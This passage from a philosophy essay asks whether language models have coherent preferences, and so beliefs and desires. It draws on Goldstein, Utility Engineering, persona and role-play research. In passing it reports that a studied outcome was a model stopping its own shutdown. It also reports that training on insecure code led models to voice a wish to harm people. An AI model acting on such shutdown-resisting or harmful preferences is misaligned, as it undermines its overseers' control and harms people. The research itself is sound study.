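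This makes post-training more important than Goldstein allows. He sets it aside because the adjusted model still outputs text based on probabilities. But suppose post-training raises the probability of the typical favourite from 0.6 to 0.95. If the model remains semantically coherent, it can no longer have cycles under greedy selection. If it doesn't, post-training might raise the probability of all three choices in an existing cycle to 0.95, and the cycle would then appear in most sampled rounds as well as under greedy selection.

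The usual form of post-training doesn't settle which of these happens. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the standard statistical model of people's preferences between responses, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a score and so can't represent a cycle. Training on such scores doesn't guarantee that a language model's own choices will be transitive. The scores compare different responses to the same prompt, whereas a preference cycle involves three prompts ("A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?"), and the scoring rule doesn't require the best answers to those prompts to be consistent with one another.

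Some models choose almost perfectly transitively in at least one setting. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked models to choose among investments described by their expected return and risk, and to reply with a single token. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, but less consistent in other ways. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how much a model favoured it, and adding a third investment that was plainly worse could change the strength of its preference between the other two. The study shows that predicting the next token is compatible with nearly transitive choices, though not that models are transitive in general, because options that differ in just two numbers are among the easiest to rank.

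Buchanan and Foster also trained an open model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices closely matched those attitudes. So developers can apparently make token probabilities follow a chosen utility function, at least for a narrow set of choices.

### Ways for a model to avoid incoherence

Goldstein considers several ways a model might escape his argument. If its earlier answers are in the same conversation, it could choose consistently with them. It could also give up semantic coherence, by answering "A or B?" and "B or C?" in the usual way and then setting its probabilities for "A or C?" so that the most likely answer fits the other two. He leaves open whether any such procedure could work for a whole language. Answering simple sentences first and making compound ones fit wouldn't be enough, because answers to simple sentences can constrain each other. If exactly one of three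 simple claims is true and the model has denied two of them, it is committed to the third.

He also thinks this would make the model worse at predicting text. If its training text often affirms A and often affirms B, the text will often affirm "A or B" too, and a model that always predicts "no" will often be wrong. Since training rewards accurate prediction, it should push models towards semantic coherence, though the reversal curse shows that it doesn't make them fully coherent.

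This reply is less convincing for close choices between actions. In the four-ranking example, the model could remove the cycle by lowering its probability for C over A from 0.6 to 0.49. If 0.6 was the correct prediction, the model would lose about 0.035 bits of accuracy per answer, which is small compared with the answer's 0.97 bits of uncertainty. Training to predict text would not encourage this change. But post-training also rewards other things, and if consistent choices earned better ratings, the small loss of accuracy would do little to prevent the change.

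A model could also average its hypotheses in an earlier layer of the network and then put all its probability on the result, much as a person who averages the chances above answers "21 per cent". Goldstein replies that training penalizes extreme predictions, and that texts about likelihoods and preferences are as varied as texts about anything else, so we shouldn't expect a model to treat them differently.

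That seems right about certainty, but under greedy selection the model doesn't need to be certain. It only needs to give the averaged answer more than half of the probability each time. Goldstein notes that the incoherence in his example about chances arises only if the most likely hypothesis has a probability below 0.5. A probability of 0.6 or 0.7 on a consistent set of answers would avoid that incoherence without being extreme. Sampling would still produce inconsistent answers in some rounds.

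### Token probabilities as a rival explanation

Even frequent preference cycles wouldn't rule out beliefs and desires if we could attribute the cycles to noise or particular biases. Goldstein thinks we can do this for people, since psychologists have traced many human errors to biases that interfere with an underlying ability to choose well. But he thinks a language model's token probabilities explain its coherent choices and its cycles equally well, so we don't need to suppose that it was pursuing a goal and that biases or noise interfered.

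If this argument works, it seems to prove more than Goldstein wants. Token probabilities also determine the choices of a model with no cycles, so that model would lack desires too, and the scope of incoherence would be irrelevant. Goldstein could say that beliefs and desires can be the better explanation only when a model's choices are coherent. But then token probabilities alone don't show that a model has no desires, and the amount of incoherence matters again.

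A lower-level explanation of behaviour doesn't usually displace one that appeals to beliefs and desires. If it did, an explanation in terms of a person's neurons would displace one in terms of her beliefs and desires. Goldstein's version of interpretationism says that a system has beliefs and desires when they explain its behaviour better than alternative hypotheses do. Lederman and Mahowald require only that they explain it well. On either version, we have to ask what kind of competing explanation the token probabilities provide.

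We could simply read ELIZA's table of stored responses, but to predict 1,225 forced choices between pairs of fifty options from a language model's token probabilities, we would need to run the model on all 1,225 questions. If its choices were fairly transitive, a single ranking of the fifty options would predict nearly all of them, including choices we hadn't yet put to the model. Saying that the model chose A because A was more probable also explains little, since it leaves out why A was more probable.

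Goldstein says there is plenty to discover about where token probabilities come from. Such discoveries could supply a better rival to explaining models' choices by their desires. Suppose models always chose whichever option their training texts praised more often, even when a ranking predicted otherwise. We could then predict their choices from the texts, and desires would add little. So the argument needs an account of where the probabilities come from that predicts choices better than a ranking does.

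The contrast between "follows its token probabilities" and "maximizes value with some noise" is also less clear than it looks. Buchanan and Foster show that, for any one prompt, these can be two descriptions of the same process. Before a model has probabilities, it has a raw score *u* for each token. We can add random noise to each score,

U = u + τε,

and pick the token with the highest total, U. Here τ is the temperature, and ε is a separate random draw for each token from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution. This procedure selects each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling does. We can therefore treat the scores as utilities and the sampling as noise.

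A Boltzmann-rational chooser picks better options more often, but not always. In a footnote, Goldstein raises the possibility that language models are rational in this looser sense and leaves it for others to explore. The model with weights of 3, 2 and 1 is an example. Its sampled answers form a cycle 20 per cent of the time, but the cycles come from noise around a fixed ranking. By Goldstein's standard, that kind of incoherence is compatible with having beliefs and desires.

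The formula doesn't settle the dispute, because it applies to one prompt at a time. It would fit the four-ranking example too, if A's score could change depending on whether A was compared with B or C. But scores support attributing desires only if the same ones work across many prompts. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether models satisfy transitivity and the other axioms, and don't claim that the formula guarantees it. Chawla and colleagues found that one ranking plus noise couldn't account for the choices in their experiments, which supports Goldstein's view of those choices.

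Hofweber and colleagues treat token probabilities as the model's beliefs, measuring how strongly it believes something by the probabilities it gives to affirmative and negative answers. Goldstein objects that beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, whereas token probabilities lead to outputs directly. He adds that token probabilities can't also measure how good the options are, because probability and value follow different rules. If two outcomes exclude each other, the probability of getting one or the other is the sum of their probabilities, while the expected value of getting one or the other lies between their individual values.

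But Goldstein admits that there could be beliefs and desires further inside the network. He imagines a person trapped in a language model who can affect the world only by controlling its token probabilities. She still has goals, and she might try to spell out "help" with the first letters of the bets she accepts. A network could similarly calculate what it believes and wants in its earlier layers and set the final probabilities accordingly. The probabilities would then carry out a decision, much as nerve signals carry out a decision to raise one's hand. Goldstein's remaining objection is that the outputs would still be too incoherent to be the product of beliefs and desires. Whether they are too incoherent depends on how many cycles there are, and he leaves that open for choices between actions.

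Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic about what next-word prediction can produce. They argue that training a model to predict words may lead it to represent the world, since a grasp of physics would help it predict the next word of a physics textbook. They also think it is natural to describe coding agents as having beliefs and desires, because these agents break a task into steps, run tests and revise plans that fail. But they note that an agent's goals come from its user's instructions and that each session typically starts with no memory of the last. They conclude that it is an open question whether language models have sufficiently stable dispositions to act. They don't discuss the earlier argument that preference cycles are inevitable.

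## The view that preferences are mostly coherent and grow more so with scale

Goldstein leaves open how common preference cycles are in choices between actions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied choices between outcomes and found few cycles in capable models. They argue that one utility function accounts for most of such a model's choices, that the fit improves as models become more capable, and that language models therefore have values "in a meaningful sense". They tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

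### The experiment

The researchers, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, wrote a list of outcomes. They give the number as 500, but *Incoherent Values?*, which reuses the list, counts 510 in 30 categories. The outcomes include receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, an asteroid devastating the Earth, and the model stopping an attempt to shut it down. In each prompt, the researchers presented two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world", asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

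They tested 18 open-source models and 5 proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked each question twenty times, ten with the two outcomes in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

The researchers estimated each model's utilities from 8,965 of the 124,750 pairs that 500 outcomes can form. Their software chose most of these as it went along, favouring pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. The researchers then checked whether the utilities predicted the model's choices on "held-out" pairs, which they drew at random and didn't use for the estimates.

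### The Thurstonian model

To turn choice probabilities into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². The chooser makes a fresh draw for each of the two outcomes and picks the higher one. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

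where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. This is similar to adding Gumbel noise to a model's scores, except that the noise has a different shape and some outcomes can be noisier than others.

Suppose $5,000 has a mean utility of 1 and a σ of 0.6, and a kayak has a mean of 0 and a σ of 0.8. The means differ by 1, and the σ of the difference is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the chooser takes the money with probability Φ(1), or 84 per cent. If a coffee mug has a mean of −1 and a σ of 0.6, the chooser prefers the kayak to the mug 84 per cent of the time and the money to the mug 99 per cent of the time.

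In this model, the outcome with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle. Single answers still can, and in this example they do about 3 per cent of the time. So a language model with many majority cycles would fit badly, while one that was merely noisy could fit well.

### What the researchers found

The version of the paper that Mazeika and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025 compares GPT-4o with a program that chooses "A" or "B" at random. The last column of the table shows how each measure correlates with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

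| Measure | Random program | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Probability that three outcomes form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (logarithm of the probability) |
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |

Confidence is the share of the twenty answers that went to the more popular outcome, averaged over pairs. The random program scores above 50 per cent because twenty random answers rarely split evenly. The researchers treat rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete, but acknowledge that a model could have high confidence without a coherent ranking.

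The figures for cycles are less clear. The paper puts the probability of a cycle below 1 per cent for the largest models, but it gives the logarithm of GPT-4o's probability as −1.61, which is about 2.5 per cent if the logarithm is in base 10, as in the paper's graph. The random program's figure is also above the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses, perhaps because of how the researchers counted ties. Even so, GPT-4o has far fewer cycles than random choice would produce.

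"Scale" here means MMLU score, not model size, and that score accounts for a little over half of the variation in how well a model's utilities predict its held-out choices. Part of the trend may come from comprehension, since a weak model that misunderstands the questions will give inconsistent answers whatever its preferences are.

The researchers also tested whether models value gambles at their expected utility, as Savage's axioms require. They estimated a model's utility for a gamble, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the more capable models' utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was closer to the average of their utilities for particular candidates winning. This result is especially relevant to interpretationism,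 because ranking outcomes that are certain involves only desires, while valuing an uncertain event also requires beliefs about how likely each result is.

When the researchers asked open questions instead of forced-choice ones, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the most capable models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained simple statistical predictors, called linear probes, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity as it read that outcome alone. The probes did little better than chance on a small Llama model, but on a 70-billion-parameter version they were nearly as accurate as the utilities estimated from choices.

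The probe result is relevant to Goldstein's concession that the network could contain beliefs and desires. The probe is applied to one outcome at a time, so something in the larger network seems to track how good an outcome is before any comparison takes place. But it might instead be tracking how favourably people write about the outcome.

### What a good fit means for interpretationism

Mazeika and colleagues don't discuss interpretationism, but if they are right, they have found the kind of case where attributing desires is safest. One ranking predicts 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices, across subjects as different as kayaks and asteroids. This is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because the ranking allows the choices to be described in fewer bits. Recording a choice for every pair of 500 outcomes takes 124,750 bits, while recording the ranking and the 8 per cent of choices that don't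 fit it takes about 54,000.

The results also cast doubt on how widely Goldstein's mechanism applies, because it needs at least one choice in each cycle to have a probability of two-thirds or less. GPT-4o's average confidence is 90.3 per cent, so its confidence must exceed two-thirds on at least 70 per cent of the pairs. Goldstein could reply that he never claimed most choices were incoherent, and that 2.5 per cent of triples still are.

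The researchers translated the questions for GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, into six other languages, reworded them, relabelled the options and added typos. Each model's estimated utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. A program that chose alphabetically would be perfectly coherent, but that rule doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices, because it would have produced very different rankings in Chinese and English.

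It matters more where the 8 per cent of errors fall. GPT-4o would get the same score if it chose at random between outcomes within about 42 places of each other in a ranking, and otherwise followed the ranking perfectly. It would then resemble the carpenter who misjudges planks of nearly equal length, and we could attribute desires to it with little hesitation. But it could also get that score if its choices made no sense on a few subjects, as with Ben and the foods.

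The utilities also depend on a model's beliefs, not just its desires. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model that already believes cancer has a cure might assign little utility to the news of one. Two models could therefore want the same things but have different utilities because they start from different beliefs. An interpreter has to work out beliefs and desires together, as Lewis does with Karl, but the forced choices reveal little about which beliefs the model started from.

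### Is a utility function cheap?

*Incoherent Values?* objects that philosophers have long thought a utility function can be fitted to almost any fixed set of choices, so finding one shows little. It cites a 2014 paper by Isaacs for this view.

If "coherent" means that a model's choices fit a ranking exactly, the view is true only if we can redescribe the options, for example by counting tea when the alternative is coffee as a different option from tea when the alternative is something else. Without such redescription, exact fits are extremely rare among the possible patterns of answers. There are 2^8,965 possible patterns of answers to 8,965 two-way questions but only about 2^3,767 rankings of 500 outcomes, so fewer than one pattern in 2^5,000 fits a ranking perfectly.

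The objection is more plausible if it is about the best available fit, since every set of choices has one. That is why testing on held-out pairs is important. The Thurstonian model has 1,000 adjustable numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome, and could fit accidental patterns in the data. But when the researchers fitted it to the random program's answers, it predicted new answers no better than a coin toss, so its success with GPT-4o can't come from flexibility alone.

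But the held-out pairs are new combinations of outcomes already on the list, and we expect desires to extend to outcomes that aren't on it. Someone who would rather have a kayak than a mug should normally also prefer a better kayak to the mug, but we can't infer anything about better kayaks from a number assigned to "You receive a kayak". *Incoherent Values?* tested models on outcomes that varied by degree in this way and found significant incoherence even in the most capable ones. A high score on held-out pairs is therefore good evidence that a model ranks the listed outcomes consistently, but weaker evidence that it has the desires we would naturally use to explain that ranking.

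### Indifference or inconsistency?

Averaging over both orders could also make incoherent choices look like indifference. GPT-4o answered "A" when "A" was $3,000 and "B" was a car, and again when the researchers swapped them, so it chose the money once and the car once. The average is 50 per cent, which the Thurstonian model treats as indifference. Confidence can't fall below 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's average was 90.3 per cent, so up to 19 per cent of its pairs could be like this one.

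Mazeika and colleagues reply that always answering "A" is how a model conveys indifference when the prompt doesn't let it say so. In a choice between money and a car, GPT-4o chose the money whichever option came first when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. So it followed position only when the options were fairly close in value. They add that, for a wide range of models, averaging over both orders made the utilities better at predicting held-out choices.

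The improvement in prediction is weaker evidence than they suggest. If a model had a bias towards the first option that had nothing to do with indifference, averaging would cancel it and improve the predictions too. The car example is better evidence, but it shows only that position matters when a preference is weak or absent.

One could test for indifference by adding a little money. A chooser who is indifferent between $3,000 and a car should take $3,100 over the car. Suppose GPT-4o instead kept answering "A" at every amount from $2,000 to $8,000. It would seem indifferent between the car and each amount, although it would presumably prefer $8,000 to $2,000. That would look more like the person who can't compare the pyramids with the panda, and no single utility for the car would describe it correctly. Mazeika and colleagues report only three amounts for this example, so we can't tell which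 description is right.

Incomplete preferences of this kind wouldn't undermine attributing desires to a model, since people have them too. It would be a more serious problem if a model's ranking changed with the order of the options. Wasson and colleagues found that pooling results from the two orders can hide such changes in moral choices.

### What random triples can miss

Three outcomes drawn at random from a varied list will usually concern different subjects, so the cycle rate can stay low even if a model is very inconsistent within each subject.

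Suppose the 510 outcomes form 30 equal categories, scattered evenly through a model's ranking. The model follows the ranking except when both outcomes belong to the same category, such as two gifts or two jobs, in which case it chooses at random. It would still look more coherent than GPT-4o by both measures, because only about 1.5 per cent of all triples would form cycles and the ranking would predict more than 98 per cent of its choices.

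Some evidence suggests that real models aren't like this. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and fitted separate utilities for outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and subject, compared with about 50 per cent if a model had chosen at random within a subject.

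These scores depend on the test, though. Religion was the most predictable of the four subjects, at 98.6 per cent, but *Incoherent Values?* found choices about religion among the less coherent when outcomes varied by degree. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* argues that a model's stated preferences can be consistent without working as incentives. An interpretationist would want a model's desires to explain what it does as well as which lettered option it picks.

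### Later tests of scale and stability

Papers disagree about whether coherence grows with scale. *AI Revealed Preferences* supports the claim, but *Incoherent Values?* found no such trend on its own test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6 per cent, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4.

These findings may be compatible. Some models in *Utility Engineering* had as few as half a billion parameters and may not have understood the questions well. Models that do understand them may have little room to improve on this kind of test, while harder tests still reveal failures that persist in more capable models.

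Later work has also questioned whether each model has one stable set of utilities. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o their questions after showing it extracts from software-engineering tasks, and found that its utilities stayed highly correlated with the originals. But two highly correlated sets of utilities can still order many pairs differently. If both sets follow bell curves, they disagree on about 14 per cent of pairs at a correlation of 0.9, and on about 4.5 per cent even at 0.99. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the context in which a model is deployed shifts its ranking of countries. A utility function fitted in one context might therefore describe the model's choices there very well but predict its choices elsewhere poorly.

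## The view that coherence belongs to a conversation or character, not to the model

If a model ranks options one way when writing a news article and another way when writing a Reddit post, no single ranking describes the model as a whole. The preferences could still be coherent if they belong to a particular conversation or character rather than to the model.

We could treat the trained model, a single fixed network that answers every prompt, as the chooser. We could also treat each conversation as a separate chooser, or the character that answers, such as the polite assistant that a company trains its chatbot to play in millions of conversations. The number of preference cycles depends on this decision, because one chooser must make all the choices in a cycle. If one chooser picks A over B and B over C while another picks C over A, the two disagree, but their choices don't count as a cycle.

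### The same questions, separately and together

Goldstein says his argument for inevitable cycles applies when each question starts a new conversation. In a single conversation, the context for the third question includes the first two answers, so the model can make its third answer consistent with them. He thinks the model can then be coherent in principle, though a particular model might still fail to be.

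His four-ranking example shows the difference. The model gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking ABC and 0.2 each to BCA, CAB and CBA. Suppose that, within a conversation, it drops any ranking that conflicts with an earlier answer and scales up the probabilities of the rest. (Goldstein doesn't specify a rule, but this one naturally extends his assumption of semantic coherence.) Once the model has picked A over B, only ABC and CAB remain, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. If it then picks B over C, only ABC remains.

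| Question | Likeliest answer in separate conversations | Likeliest answer in one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A (0.6) | A (0.6) |
| B or C? | B (0.6) | B (0.67) |
| C or A? | C (0.6) | A (1.0) |

When the questions are asked in the same conversation, the cycle disappears under greedy selection. Under sampling, the rate of cycles also falls, from 28 per cent to zero, because the model in effect samples one ranking and keeps to it.

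But the order of the questions can change which ranking the model ends up with. If the user starts with "C or A?", greedy selection picks C, which rules out ABC and leaves only rankings that put C above A. Two users who ask the same three questions in different orders could therefore encounter choosers with opposite preferences between A and C.

### Sticking to an earlier answer

Goldstein compares this behaviour to resolute choice. A resolute chooser makes a choice and later sticks to actions that fit it, even when her current desires favour something else. Suppose the stamp collector with cyclic preferences has chosen A over B and B over C. If she is resolute, she will refuse to swap A for C even though she still prefers C, so the dealer can't keep taking her money.

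Goldstein leaves open which of two descriptions fits a language model that behaves like this. Its first answers might give it coherent desires for the rest of the conversation, or its desires might stay cyclic, with its earlier choices overriding the desire that would otherwise have decided its final choice.

Both descriptions predict the same answer to "C or A?", so researchers need other evidence. They could edit the transcript to show the model choosing B over A and C over B. If the model is following the elimination rule, it would then choose C over A as readily as it chose A over C before the edit. A person with a steady preference for A would object that she never gave those answers.

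A defender of conversation-level agents could reply that the edited transcript creates a new agent with new desires. On that view, though, we could predict the final answer just by reading the transcript, as we could predict Ben's choices by reading his card, so desires would add little to the explanation. They would add more if they also explained behaviour that the transcript leaves open. Suppose A is a seaside holiday, and the model later plans the user's year with long stays by the sea, without being asked to choose between holidays again. That would be better evidence of a preference for A than a third answer that fits the first two.

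### Role-play and simulated authors

The conversation-level view has a precedent in work on role-play. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest that a chatbot plays a character without settling in advance which one. At any point, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each addition narrows the range.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot that agrees to play need not have picked an object. It can give answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the user gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object. A model that eliminates rankings as it answers is similar, because before the first question there is no fact about which ranking the conversation will end with.

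Shanahan and colleagues write about models before post-training. They deny that the underlying system has preferences, and say only that a character can appear to have them. An interpretationist will find it hard to claim only that much, because calling a character's behaviour role-play doesn't make desires a worse explanation of it.

The chatbot's second reply is a more serious problem, because Lewis counts how a subject would behave in other circumstances, and in slightly different circumstances the same conversation might have produced the opposite preferences. Shanahan and colleagues mention that the chatbot could avoid this in the guessing game by recording its object in a hidden monologue before play begins. A model in a reasoning mode could similarly write down a ranking and consult it when answering later questions.

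Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested whether a network trained on contradictory text can produce consistent documents. He invented an encyclopedia with three equally common kinds of author. The first kind believed one set of claims, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, including the claims that contradicted each other. He then trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten claims each, without labels showing who wrote them.

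The network's articles contradicted one another, but 64 per cent of them fitted one of the first two kinds of author. Andreas could identify the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy from the network's internal activity halfway through an article. When he set that activity to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's claims 89 per cent of the time. He concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent view of its toy world, and that beliefs belong only to the authors it simulates.

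But the other 36 per cent of the articles fitted only the author who believed both sets of claims. A network that imitates its sources well will imitate incoherent authors too, so treating each document or conversation as a separate agent doesn't guarantee coherent agents.

### Evidence from single conversations

Experiments on longer conversations show that earlier text affects a model's answers, but not that it removes preference cycles. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers to the same final message with and without the preceding conversation, and estimated that 44.7 per cent differed materially. We would expect this if each conversation were a separate chooser, but also if the earlier messages simply contained useful information. The answers given with the full conversation scored higher for user satisfaction, which fits the second explanation.

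*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) measured how far a model's behaviour on one turn carries over to the next. On its scale, where 1 means no carry-over, the average was 1.06 in conversations that jumped between topics and much higher in those that stayed on one topic. So a model might answer a series of questions about holidays consistently, but become less consistent once the user asks about something else.

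Carry-over can also produce the wrong kind of consistency. Shanahan and colleagues stress that language models readily continue a pattern in their context. If a model's first four answers all happen to be "A", it might keep answering "A" whichever option that letter labels. Its answers would then depend more on the labels and less on any ranking of the options.

Developers treat changes of preference within a conversation as errors. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of how well models handle long conversations, includes cases where a model that has called chocolate the best dessert must not later call ice cream the best without a reason. To test Goldstein's suggestion directly, researchers could ask a model to choose between many pairs of options in one conversation, repeat the same pairs in separate conversations, and compare how often its preferences form cycles.

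### Characters that last across conversations

On Goldstein's version, the agent disappears when the conversation ends. Post-training might create something more durable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as it does to a character in a story, even if it is risky to attribute them to the model.

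Part of their evidence comes from side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code without being asked may also start to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that the training makes the Assistant more like the kind of person who would secretly write such code. The wider change doesn't occur if the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that training a model on stories about human characters can also give the Assistant those characters' traits. So traits seem to change in groups, as they would if they belonged to a single character. However, a character with linked traits could still have cyclic preferences.

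A lasting character would also help explain a result that the conversation-level view doesn't. Mazeika and colleagues showed GPT-4o one pair of outcomes per prompt, so it couldn't consult its earlier answers, yet its choices formed few cycles. Something besides the transcript must have kept them consistent. It could have been the Assistant or the model as a whole.

The Assistant isn't perfectly stable, however. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts. They used the difference between the average activity in these roles and the model's normal activity to measure how closely a model is acting as its usual Assistant. Coding and practical questions kept the models close to the Assistant, but conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, often moved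 them away from it. The researchers conclude that post-training ties a model to the Assistant only loosely. A single conversation might therefore contain more than one character.

Even ordinary writing tasks change a model's choices. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The rankings were similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death in that region when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of the regions when it had no task.

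Ordinary noise probably doesn't explain these shifts. In a related test of country preferences on a Llama model, changing the task made a significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for changing the wording and 5 per cent for changing the temperature.

This doesn't necessarily show that the Assistant's own preferences changed. Someone writing a school essay may choose the conclusion that suits an essay rather than the one she favours. The researchers acknowledge that they can't distinguish changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it infers the user expects. If the inferred expectations changed, a stable desire to write what each user wants could explain many of the shifts. Otherwise, either the Assistant's preferences are unstable or different characters are answering.

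A change of task also can't explain every failure of coherence on the character view. *Incoherent Values?* found incoherent choices in ordinary forced-choice tests, where one would expect the Assistant to be answering, so the Assistant itself may be incoherent about some things.

### An incoherent model with coherent conversations

A hypothetical model would draw a random ranking of fifty options at the start of each conversation and follow it perfectly until the end. If researchers asked about each of the 1,225 pairs in a separate conversation, the answers would look like coin tosses, but a single ranking would predict every answer if they asked about all the pairs in one conversation.

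An interpretationist could reasonably say that this model has no desires about the fifty options, but that each conversation creates an agent that does have them. A model's preferences can therefore be widely incoherent across conversations but have little or no incoherence within any one of them. Conversely, a model might have a stable ranking across separate conversations but drift away from it during a long one.

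Such desires would last only as long as the conversation, and a company couldn't find out what the next chooser will want by studying the previous one. A character that appeared in many conversations would be easier to study, because we could learn something about the others from any one of them.

### The objection from dividing too finely

If we can divide a chooser however we like, we can make any behaviour coherent. Given any list of forced choices and any ranking of the options, each choice agrees either with the ranking or with its reverse, so we can divide the choices between two coherent choosers. In the A, B, C cycle, a chooser with the ranking ABC picks A over B and B over C, and one with the ranking CBA picks C over A. We could divide choices made by coin toss in the same way.

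Describing 1,225 coin tosses as the work of two choosers fails Dennett's test. We would need to record which chooser made each choice, which takes about 1,225 bits, as many as recording the choices themselves. The description is therefore no shorter, and it predicts nothing. For the same reason, Chawla and colleagues' finding that several rankings describe a model's choices better than one doesn't by itself show that the model contains several choosers.

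Coherence within a conversation means little unless the conversation includes many choices. A conversation with only one choice can't contain a cycle, and even random choices between each pair of three options are transitive 75 per cent of the time.

So we need a way to count choosers that doesn't depend on how coherent their choices are. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, instead proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona partly by its consistent values. These definitions may suit their purposes, but if we used them to pick out choosers, the choosers would be coherent by definition.

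Choices alone may not show how many choosers produced them. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to spicy noodles but switches to the noodles when the menu adds a worse noodle dish. On one theory, she has stable desires but only partial access to them, and the worse dish gives her a hint about how much she likes the noodles. On a rival theory with the same mathematics, her tendency to give different answers is itself the preference. A model's varying answers could similarly come from one chooser with unreliable access to a single ranking, or from several choosers with different rankings.

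The boundaries of a conversation are more promising, since we can find them without looking at the answers. They also have a causal basis, because earlier text affects later answers in the same conversation but normally not in others. But they aren't always the right boundaries. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses Chalmers's point that a company's software may switch between a standard model and a reasoning model during one conversation. If the two models have different preferences, treating the conversation as one chooser can create apparent cycles.

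Characters are harder to mark off from outside. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that users can recognize something as typical of Claude without having identified the technical boundaries of what they are talking to. So we can't infer from a familiar style how many choosers there are.

A model's internal activity could provide a better test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of activity linked to character traits appear early in pre-training and can still be used to change the finished model's behaviour. Researchers could group a model's choices by its position on Lu and colleagues' scale when it made each one, fit a ranking to half of each group's choices, and try to predict the other half. If the groups correspond to different choosers, each group's ranking should predict that group's remaining choices better than a ranking fitted to all the groups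 together or to a random group of choices of the same size.

Lu and colleagues also reduced harmful and bizarre replies by keeping a model's activity within its normal range on the scale. If changes of character cause preference cycles, this intervention should make the cycles rarer. If it doesn't, and sorting the choices doesn't improve predictions either, we would have little reason to describe an incoherent model as a collection of coherent characters.

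## The view that preference cycles do not decide whether a model has mental states

Many philosophers think that fish and spiders have beliefs and desires, usually without first checking whether the animals' preferences are transitive. Some theories of mind suggest treating language models the same way. On some of these theories, evidence other than a model's preferences can show that it has mental states. Others count incoherence as a fault that a thinker can have, so it doesn't prove that a model has no mental states. All of these theories still require some coherence, though often among beliefs or actions instead of preferences.

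### Inventing a name

Lederman and Mahowald find evidence of mental states in the way models use new names. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

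Most words in a model's output could get their meaning from its training text, as the words on a photocopy get theirs from the original page. But if a model calls Robespierre "Marion Starlight" and nobody in its training text did, the name can't have got its reference that way. On a standard theory of naming, associated with the philosopher Saul Kripke, whoever introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone in particular. The simplest explanation is therefore that the model intended the name to refer to Robespierre.

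The intention might instead belong to a human, but Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with each candidate. It can't come from the people who rate outputs in post-training, because models without post-training could probably do the task too. It can't come from the developers either, because two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's names referred to anyone. The user's intentions aren't needed, since the name would still refer if a random process had happened to produce the prompt. They find the reader the most promising candidate, but a frog that had evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before rainy days would also inform an English-speaking listener without its croak being a word.

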